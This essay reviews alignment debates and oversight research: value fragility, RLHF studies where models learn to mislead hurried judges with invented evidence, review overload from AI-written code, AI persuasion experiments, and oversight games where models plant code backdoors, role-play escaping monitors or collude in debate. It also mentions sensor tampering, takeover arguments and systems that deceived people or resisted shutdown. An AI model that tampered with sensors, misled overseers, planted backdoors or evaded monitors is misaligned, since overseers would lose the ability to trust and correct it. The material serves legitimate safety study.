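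A reader of Yudkowsky's post had a related worry, that a future based on some weighted sum of everybody's morality might still be horrifying. Yudkowsky answered that the horror probably wouldn't last long. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) observes that the standard theoretical arguments for fragility apply equally to slight differences between humans, and even to one person at different times. Anyone who fully accepts those arguments should either fear nearly everyone or explain why an AI system's differences would be of a worse kind.

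### Faces without noses

Grace uses d for the distance between a trained system's values and the intended ones. Because the number of training examples is finite, d will not be zero, but more data should reduce it. People also seem to learn many of their values from examples, so d might be no larger than the ordinary differences between people. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share its trainers' values until it is free to act on its own, because its actual values could be almost anything. She finds it plausible that d is very small if developers can avoid creating such a system.

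She also objects to the word "fragile". Yudkowsky's examples remove one component of value entirely, so they are weak evidence about the effects of smaller errors. One could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks typical, but machine learning systems that learn to produce faces from many examples do not leave out the nose. Grace looked at a website of computer-generated faces and found almost none with obvious deformities.

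A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may well forget the nose. Grace guesses that in 2009 the plan seemed closer to writing values down, and that people remembered the conclusion without revising it for systems that learn from data. This criticism of the original examples seems right, because a language model is trained on many complaints about boredom, and it is hard to see how it could miss the idea altogether.

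Grace adds that she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. A system might have a slightly different concept of justice, or give satisfaction slightly too much weight relative to joy, but neither sounds like the loss of everything worthwhile.

### Two meanings of a small error

Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein offered a candidate for such a catastrophic difference in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They first conceded that one kind of small error is harmless. Let U(s) be the true value of a state of the world s, and let U′(s) be the value that a system's learned objective gives it. If the two differ by at most a small ε in every state, the choice the system ranks highest will be almost as good as the best one.

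Suppose s* is the state with the highest true utility U, and s′ is the state the system chooses. The learned objective scores s′ at most ε above U(s′), scores s* at most ε below U(s*), and scores s′ at least as high as s*, so U(s′) ≥ U(s*) − 2ε. If the error is never more than 0.01, the loss in true utility is never more than 0.02, however powerful the system is.

But training does not guarantee such a bound. Jenner and Treutlein worry about an objective that is close to perfect in situations people easily understand and completely wrong in others. Their example is a system that tampers with the sensors its overseers rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. People who rate outcomes by what the sensors show will rate the tampering highly, and training on their ratings will teach the system that tampering is good.

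A learned objective can have a tiny average error and still lead a capable system to choose a terrible plan. Suppose a system can choose among a million plans. The objective scores 999,999 of them exactly right, and all of those have a true value between 0 and 1. The remaining plan has a true value of −100, but the objective scores it at 2 because the people who supply the ratings mistake it for a good plan. The average error is about 0.0001. An overseer who checks 1,000 plans at random has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the bad one, and so does a weak system that considers only 1,000 random plans before choosing. A system that can consider all million plans will pick the bad one every time.

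This kind of error also lies outside Grace's region, because even people who disagree about justice or joy would presumably all object to the tampering if they knew about it. More data of the same sort would not help either. Jenner and Treutlein argue that even a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to every comparison would not be safe to optimize, because what looks good to people can differ from what they would endorse if they knew more and had longer to think.

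Their answer about faces is similar. A network that generates typical faces reproduces a pattern it has many examples of, whereas nobody has examples of superhuman performance. An obvious way to go beyond the examples is to train a network to recognize faces and then search for the image it rates most highly. They noted that, in 2022, this search did not produce a face.

Grace and her critics are to some extent describing different uses of a learned model. Her comparison with face generators suits a system that imitates what thoughtful people do. The face recognizer is a better comparison for a system that searches for whatever a learned standard rates highest. Developers of language models usually do both, first training a model to imitate human text and then rewarding it for answers that score well.

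### Knowing values and acting on them

Grace suggests that a system that learned her values as well as existing systems have learned faces might carry them out better than she does. But as Bengio pointed out, a system may understand what people want and still not do it. Similarly, MIRI's *The Problem* says that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without having human values. Jenner and Treutlein add that the system's knowledge won't help unless developers find a way to get the system to pursue its best understanding of what people want.

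Knowing human concepts may still help AI systems acquire values close to human ones. Carlsmith points out that the systems learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from a vast amount of human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways. He thinks this makes those concepts more likely, though not certain, to shape what the systems pursue.

Accuracy on familiar cases also doesn't show how a system would judge unfamiliar ones, such as a plan to replace a city's inhabitants with simulated copies who report being happier. Human writing contains some opinions about such plans, mostly from philosophers and novelists, but little settled judgment for a system to learn. Grace could fairly reply that if people themselves might reach different conclusions after reflection, there is no single correct answer for a system to be far from. That reply works where people are undecided,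 but not where they would agree once they understood what was happening, as with the sensors. A more capable system will probably find more options that people have trouble understanding.

### The exchanges of 2025

By 2025, the pessimists were relying less on the danger of leaving out a value. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, choosing the right goal for a system, from inner alignment, getting any particular goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. On this view, developers cannot yet reliably give a system a goal, so they are not yet at the point where a badly specified one could hurt them. Grace's point about noses has less force against this argument, because the argument does not depend on anyone forgetting to specify a value.

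*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, brought the argument to a wide audience. Its central thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. The book relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. As *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* summarizes it, natural selection favored eating energy-rich food and produced creatures with a taste for sweetness. That taste was close enough until people found sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy.

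The philosopher William MacAskill, in a review of the book, accepted the comparison as a way to show that training doesn't automatically produce what the trainers wanted, but rejected it as a guide to how hard alignment is. He argued that evolution was not directed at producing creatures that would maximize their genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do something equivalent. They can also observe a system in many carefully chosen environments, shape its behavior more precisely, look inside it to a limited extent, and train away a general tendency to seek power.

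These are real advantages, but the book's argument doesn't rest only on the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that some flaws will stay hidden until it is too late, for example those that appear only after an AI system has reflected on its goals or built other systems. Testing in many environments is least helpful for the most important situation, in which a system really could take power, because a capable system might not believe a test that simulates it, just as a person told in an experiment that he had become absolute ruler of the world would not believe it.

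In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, MacAskill explained that he considers the risk serious and had put it at 1 to 10 percent, but that he objects to the book's confidence. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively. MacAskill asked how anyone can be so sure that alignment work, if it is insufficient now, will remain so even with help from AI systems roughly as capable as people. A review in Lawfare also called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because the difficulty of alignment remains an open question.

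Carlsmith concedes more to the pessimists than Grace does. For the sake of argument, he accepts that if a system pursues long-term outcomes with extreme power, and its values are not exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to humans. He also thinks current techniques will probably fail to produce exactly right values, but he denies that developers need to produce them. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign AI" for a system whose values are good enough to be trusted with the whole future without further correction. Carlsmith would rather build something closer to what Yudkowsky calls "corrigible AI", which has imperfect values but follows instructions and does not resist correction or seize power.

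He adds that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover also applies to a system with perfect long-term values, since power would help it pursue them. Making a system's values more accurate would therefore not, by itself, keep people in control. It would help if the system were averse to certain actions, such as deceiving an overseer, whatever their consequences.

Carlsmith thinks this aversion can tolerate more error. He imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. The system will be safe as long as the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. He compares this to recognizing cats. A network with an odd concept of a cat can still identify cats in unfamiliar photographs reliably enough for practical use, but it would need a much more accurate concept to produce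 the most catlike image possible.

The comparison is helpful, but optimization can still undermine a rule against dishonesty. A system that searches hard for a profitable plan may find one that schmonesty permits but honesty forbids, much as Bengio's lawyers find loopholes in a tax code. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and regards it as one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigible AI. The other is giving the rule the right weight. If it is too weak, the system will break it when the stakes are high, and if it is too strong, the system may become too cautious to be useful.

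How serious the first obstacle is depends on how many harmful plans are available and how hard the system searches for them. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about systems of intermediate capability than about superintelligence, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down power. (He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, and said that he was speaking only for himself.)

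### What would count as evidence

High scores on ethics tests don't support either side, because both expect a capable system to know the right answers. Grace suggests that if she is right, someone told about a system's intentions might be unable to guess whether it was an AI or a human, and a system trained to care about what a particular person cares about might be hard to tell apart from that person. This would be especially strong evidence if it held for decisions unlike any in the training data.

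For a sharper test, researchers could ask people to judge the options that a learned objective ranks highest, then explain exactly how each result came about and ask again. If approval fell after the explanation, and fell further when the system had searched harder, the errors would be of the kind that Jenner and Treutlein fear. If approval held up even when the system had searched hard, Grace's optimism would look much better founded.

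A simpler version of this test is to find the most catlike image, but researchers would have to agree on how to run it. Carlsmith found that image generators give quite reasonable results when asked for such an image. He leans toward searching directly for the image that a network is most confident is a cat instead, because a system may not be able to describe what it would rate most highly.

Researchers could test Carlsmith's view by training systems to follow instructions in one range of situations and examining their mistakes in very different ones. Mistakes that were merely strange would support him, while regular power-seeking would support Yudkowsky and Soares. In November 2025, he knew of no especially worrying case in which an AI system had gone rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal of its own. Systems that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly did so for recognizable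 reasons, such as finishing a task, though he warned that this could change fast.

Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about alignment tend to count bad behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence while ignoring good behavior. MIRI has a reason to discount the good behavior, since many of the problems it expects with superintelligence do not arise naturally in weaker systems. But if today's systems are too weak for their good behavior to be reassuring, their bad behavior cannot be strong evidence for MIRI's view either, unless its cause would persist as the systems grow more capable.

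## Why does human checking fall behind?

Developers cannot directly measure most of what they want from a language model's answers, so they train the model to score well on a reward model that predicts people's ratings. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters are the overseers, and training rewards whatever they approve, including what they approve by mistake. Jenner and Treutlein's sensor example illustrates the same weakness.

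### How a judge's errors enter the objective

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model picks up the mistakes of its human judges. Developers care about whether answers are correct. Experts with unlimited time could usually determine this, but using them for training would be too expensive. Developers instead collect judgments from individual people in a hurry, who may overlook subtle errors or approve an answer because it is long and assertive. Even these judgments are too expensive to collect for every answer during training, so the language model learns from a reward model that imitates them.

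If the language model exploits only quirks of the reward model, the harm is limited because people recognize the bad answers when they see them. But people don't notice bad answers that result from their own errors in the same way.

If a judge misses one flaw in ten, the effect on training depends on which flaws she misses. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to hard questions, of which 100 are sound and 900 are flawed, with 90 answers for each of ten kinds of flaw. She approves the 100 sound answers and about 90 flawed ones whether her misses are random or she always catches nine of the kinds and never the tenth (say, an invented source that looks genuine). The model then learns to produce answers in the proportions she approved, and she judges again, round after round. The last column of the table assumes that she also rejects one sound answer in ten, perhaps because honest answers sometimes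 admit doubt and the ones with invented sources never do.

| Rounds of training | Flawed answers, random lapses | Flawed answers, one blind spot | Flawed answers, a blind spot she slightly prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 47% | 53% |
| 10 | about 0% | 47% | 72% |
| 20 | about 0% | 47% | 88% |

Repeated training removes the effect of a checker's random lapses. If she has a blind spot for invented sources, training removes the nine flaws she can see, but the share of answers with an invented source rises from 9 to 47 percent. If she slightly prefers those answers, training keeps selecting for them. Her approval rate rises from 18 percent to about 99 percent after 20 rounds, so the model looks nearly perfect by the only measure she has.

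A weak model may never find the blind spot in human checking. If it cannot invent a source that looks genuine, no such source appears in its answers, and training cannot select for inventing them.

Adding judges helps if they miss different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. The study found that two human reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism of the same part only 3.4 percent of the time. A panel of people therefore probably catches much more than any one member, although some of the differences between reviewers may be a matter of taste. AI reviewers overlapped with one another 20.9 percent of the time, so a second AI reviewer probably adds less than a second person would.

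### An experiment and its correction

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead people without anyone intending it. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. To judge the answers, the researchers hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

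In a pilot study, students judging programs relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this weakness, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that the human judges approved.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
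| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three settings. The judges spent slightly longer on each program after the models were trained than before, so they had not become lazier. Before training, the models' wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence, including statistics, was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

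Researchers often cited this result as a natural case of misalignment, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that the remaining text was too short to answer the question in about 87 percent of cases. The reward model never received the passage, so it could not judge whether an answer was correct. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

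Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't explain all of the original result. They did not repeat the human study, and they retrained in only one of the three settings. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real judges often lack the time to read everything, but the original paper had not mentioned the limit.

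The human judges did approve more wrong outputs, so the error rates are accurate for those particular models. They are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, and the effects are probably a different size in current systems. But the correction also supports a narrower version of the claim, because a reward model without access to the facts can reward only plausibility, whereas the model learned to give correct answers when the facts were available. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial products trained on their users' reactions. It is therefore crucial how much the judges can see, and each of the three kinds of capability gap limits this in a different way.

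### More work than reviewers can read

A judge who could assess any single item may still fail because too many arrive. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90 percent of all pull requests as AI-authored.

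The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Humans reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, and human reviewers commented on 21 percent, down from 39 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent of pull requests.

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. The number with a human review rose from 89 to about 211, while the number without one rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but roughly doubled their approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give, even when there is more code to review.

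The usual measures of quality showed little sign of the change. Reverts, which undo earlier code changes, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. He and his colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, but it fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the share left unmerged rose by two thirds.

Flat revert rates could mean that review was still good, that the new code needed less of it, or that people were missing more faults. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. They would revert 5 percent of changes if 10 percent were faulty and people noticed half of those, or if 20 percent were faulty and people noticed a quarter.

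He and colleagues argue that lenient review would have led to more reverts and more repairs soon afterwards, but they found neither. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. That is reasonable evidence against faults that break a product within days, but they concede that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. However, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

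The study shows that human checking became thinner, but not that it became worse at protecting the product. The company could test this by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of merged changes without a time limit, or by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

Overloaded reviewers tend to use shortcuts, and AI can make a shortcut worthless. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of scientific papers have long treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking. This worked when writing well took effort, but with AI, one author can now produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing, which removes a bad signal but doesn't give them more time.

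### Proofs that few people can follow

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 372 groups. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Only a few specialists could judge such a proof, and they may need months or years to do it.

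OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the 722 released. Like the revert rate, this figure includes only errors that somebody found, in this case within the first few days.

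Mathematicians don't have to search for errors in the arguments of some of the manuscripts, because OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten other results, released in August with Lean versions of all the proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that these Lean files contained no instance of "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step. The October release doesn't include Lean versions of all its proofs, and OpenAI acknowledges that the proofs without one may contain errors.

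Lean's proof checker needs no insight into the problem, and it rejects a false step whether it comes from a brilliant system or a student. This largely closes the knowledge gap when it comes to checking the argument. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is greater than a million, because there are no such numbers. It could be hard to spot a mistake like this in a long list of technical definitions, but reading the definitions is still much less work than following hundreds of pages of argument.

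Mathematicians' early verdicts have mostly been cautious. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, and no independent confirmation of the most famous claims has appeared. An article in The Conversation, summarized in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), describes a senior researcher who looked up a problem that had long interested him and found the manuscript so unclear that, as a journal reviewer, he would have rejected it at once. He did not show that the proof was wrong, and it could still be correct, but an overseer can't do much with a proof that nobody understands unless there is a formal version.

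Mathematics is probably the easiest field in which to check work beyond the overseer's own ability, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and can write one in a formal language that a machine can check. Even there, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that research-level proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Nobody has a comparable language for medical policies or business strategies.

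### Persuading the checker

An overseer with enough time and knowledge may still reach the wrong verdict if the system influences her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

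The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI systems.

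The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI systems' advantage in persuasion in these text conversations seems to have come from speed and volume. The systems wrote replies averaging 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

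The participants were also poor at detecting false claims. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

It is unclear how far this applies to someone who oversees an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that a misaligned system could sway its auditors but didn't test it. Their AI systems were instructed to persuade, and their participants were members of the public talking about policy. An auditor can anticipate being misled, check claims before deciding, and insist on short, slow answers, a restriction that removed the AI systems' advantage in the experiment. But she might also have less time and more to read than the participants did.

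When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help an overseer who can reconsider her decisions, but not one who had to approve something irreversible on the day of the conversation.

### Checking and doing

Checking an answer often takes far less ability than producing it, which is why people can sometimes supervise a system more capable than they are. Finding the two factors of 8,051 requires some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. A beginner who loses every game of chess can still recognize checkmate. In cases like these, the standard is clear and the checker has all the information she needs.

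Developers can train models most intensively on tasks whose answers are easy to check, because it is easy to reward the models correctly on them. Rapid progress in mathematics and in code with good tests is therefore weak evidence that people could catch the same systems' mistakes on tasks that are harder to check.

Checking is harder when the checker has to show that something is absent. However many tests an ordinary program passes, it may still have a fault that another test would reveal. The students in Wen's study wrote only a few tests each, so they could mistake a wrong program for a correct one. Similarly, to find out whether a report on a drug leaves out a side effect, the checker may have to repeat much of the research.

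Delay causes a different problem. Suppose a system makes one investment a day, and each takes two years to show whether it was wise. By the time the first result arrives, the system has made about 730 decisions, and the overseer has approved all of them without knowing how any would turn out. Developers who don't want to wait that long will train the system on some early sign of success, such as an analyst's opinion, but that sign is a proxy objective with the usual weaknesses. Code that is hard to maintain poses the same problem, because the difficulty may appear only when somebody tries to change it years later.

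Open-ended goals leave the checker without a clear standard. If a city asks an AI system for a plan to improve its transport, officials can compare the plan with others they know about, but they can't tell how much better an unknown alternative would have been. They may not even realize that certain actions were open to the system, a condition economists call unawareness. They could approve a mediocre or subtly self-serving plan because it is better than anything they had thought of.

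An overseer cannot see some faults in an AI system's work unless she is as skilled as the system. Similarly, a chess beginner can recognize checkmate but usually cannot tell, midway through a game between strong players, whether giving up a queen is a brilliant sacrifice or a blunder. Aids for overseers, such as debate between AI systems, are meant to break such judgments into parts that a weaker judge can check. The beginner can also wait for the result, since losing a game does little harm, and Samuel could learn in the same way from his checkers program's victories over him. But an overseer who must approve an irreversible action has to judge it before she sees the outcome.

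## How wide a gap can an overseer bridge?

Debate is one of several scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. How well such a method works must depend on how much weaker the overseer is. Researchers long described this dependence only in words, although regulators of other dangerous technologies use numbers. American nuclear regulators, for example, expect a reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) made a first attempt at similar numbers for AI oversight.

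### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between AI models. The Guard plays the overseer, and the Houdini tries to get something past it. After many games between different pairs of models, the researchers rate each model once as a Guard and once as a Houdini, using chess's Elo system. The Guard's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10ᵈ), where d is the Houdini's lead in rating points divided by 400. The Guard wins half the time when the two are level, about 24 percent of the time when it is 200 points behind, 9 percent when it is 400 behind, and 1 percent when it is 800 behind.

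The researchers measured a model's general capability separately from its rating in the game, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They assume that the game rating depends on general capability in three stages. Below some minimum capability, a player is too weak to play sensibly, and small improvements don't help. Above the minimum, its game rating rises in a straight line, by α points for every point of general capability. Eventually it plays as well as the game allows, and its rating levels off. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one is more capable in general.

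The researchers checked this pattern on a game in which two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of five every time. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose for better ones, and leveled off once the models found the strategy. The fit was looser among the weaker models, possibly because Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect what people like rather than how capable a model is.

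A Guard that reaches the upper plateau already plays perfectly, so a more intelligent Houdini is no more likely to beat it. Lean's proof checker is in roughly this position when it checks a proof that contains a false step, because it rejects the step however intelligent the prover is.

On the sloping part, the effect of a 400-point gap in general capability depends on the slope, which reflects how much the extra capability helps a Houdini get past an overseer. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general capability are evenly matched, and the Houdini then gains 400 points. If the Houdini's slope is 1, the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 9 percent. With a slope of 2 it would fall to 1 percent, and with a slope of 0 it would stay at 50 percent.

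### Four games

Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a third model, the Guard, decides who is right without access to the source text. On a set of questions designed to expose common misconceptions, more capable Guards did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth, capability made little difference for either the Guard or the debaters.

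Mafia is a party game in which one player is secretly a killer and five villagers try to identify him through discussion before he eliminates too many of them. More capable models were better in both roles, but skill as a villager improved faster with capability than skill as the killer.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong output for one input the Houdini has chosen. The Guard then inspects the code. Houdinis improved faster than Guards in this game, but this seems to reflect skill at programming more than skill at deception. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but the Guards caught working backdoors about as often whether a stronger or a weaker Houdini had written them.

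The last game, Wargames, is a story about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI got out. Stronger monitors prevented more escapes, but stronger AIs did not escape more often. The narrator's habits may partly explain why. For example, in 12 percent of the games it introduced a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate.

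### Passing trust up a chain

An overseer facing a much stronger system might do better to proceed in stages. She could use a model she trusts to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check an even stronger one, and so on up to the system she is worried about. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It makes the gap at each stage smaller, but it works only if every stage succeeds.

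In one of their examples, the final system is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general capability but only 300 points ahead in the game, and both slopes are 1. The game therefore favors the Guard by 200 points when the two sides are equally capable. A Guard that faces the final system directly wins 15.1 percent of the time. With one intermediate model halfway up, each Guard faces a Houdini 250 points more capable and so 50 points ahead in the game. Each Guard then wins 42.9 percent of the time, and both win 18.4 percent of the time. With three stages, each Guard wins more than half the time, but the chance that all three win falls to 16.4 percent.

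The table applies the same formula, with the same 500-point gap in general capability, to games that favor the Guard by different amounts.

| Guard's advantage at equal capability | One stage | Two stages | Three stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 200 points | 15.1% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 10.7% |
| 600 points | 64.0% | 77.9% | 78.8% | 76.1% |

If the game favors neither side, dividing the gap into stages makes oversight less likely to succeed, because a Guard that is equal to its opponent loses half the time and each stage adds another chance to lose. Engels and colleagues prove that a single stage is best in this case. A chain of trusted models helps only if the oversight method already gives the overseer a considerable advantage over an equally capable opponent. Even with a 600-point advantage, the best chain in the table fails about one time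 in five.

For their own four games, the researchers calculated the success rate at a 400-point gap with the best number of stages.

| Game | Guard's rating as capability rises | Houdini's rating as capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

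Debate is less of an exception than it appears. A judge who guesses at random picks the right debater half the time, so 51.7 percent is barely better than chance. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

The low figure for Wargames, where extra capability hardly helps the AI, depends on the starting levels as well as the slopes. If weak monitors lose to nearly any opponent, a chain that begins with a weak monitor will probably fail in its first stages, before it reaches the stronger monitors.

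The estimates are not precise enough to justify the decimals. The models in the study ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so a 400-point gap is wider than any the researchers observed. They extended their straight lines beyond the data and assumed that the trends would not plateau. They also ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, on models much weaker than those of late 2026.

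The games are also very different from real supervision. The Houdinis misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and Engels and colleagues note that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The backdoors were short and often obvious to a human reader. Debate works only if the debaters really oppose each other, but two capable systems might collude against the judge. The judge in Debate also had to pick a winner, while a real overseer can delay a verdict when unsure.

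But a real system may also get more than one chance. Engels and colleagues consider what happens if such oversight has to be repeated many times and a single failure means losing control for good. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of still being in control drops below half after 69 attempts. At 0.01 percent, this takes about 6,900 attempts. A success rate that is excellent for a single experiment could be far too low for a process that companies repeat with every new model.

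### Debate and weak-to-strong generalization

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first proposed using debate in this way. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tried it with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, as did Kenton and colleagues in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Engels and colleagues report that both studies found a judge can become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model.

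There is evidence that AI systems are good at persuading people of false claims, but a debate has a persuader on each side. If a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, making both debaters more persuasive should help the judge. It may not help if the judge can't follow the arguments, or if one answer sounds better whether or not it is true.

The 2024 experiments covered only a few models and did not compare judges of different ability. Engels and colleagues made that comparison, and their results both strengthened and weakened the case for debate. They confirmed that better judges usually decide more accurately and that better debaters don't cancel this out, but they also found that little of the advantage remains when the judge is far less capable than the debaters.

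In weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues explored in a 2023 paper of that name, a strong model trains on a weak model's answers, and nobody checks the strong model's work afterwards. The strong model sometimes ends up more accurate than the answers it learned from, even though one would expect it to copy their mistakes.

Researchers can express such a result as a share of the gap. Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model gets 80 percent after training on correct answers but 70 percent after training on the weak model's answers. Training on the weak model's answers has then recovered half of the gap. A high share on today's test questions would be encouraging, but calculating it requires the correct answers. Nobody has those in the most important case, where the system knows more than anyone who could check it.

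As with human judges, systematic mistakes are probably worse than random ones. If the weak model labels every wolf as a dog, the strong model can learn that rule.

### Overseers that make the same mistakes

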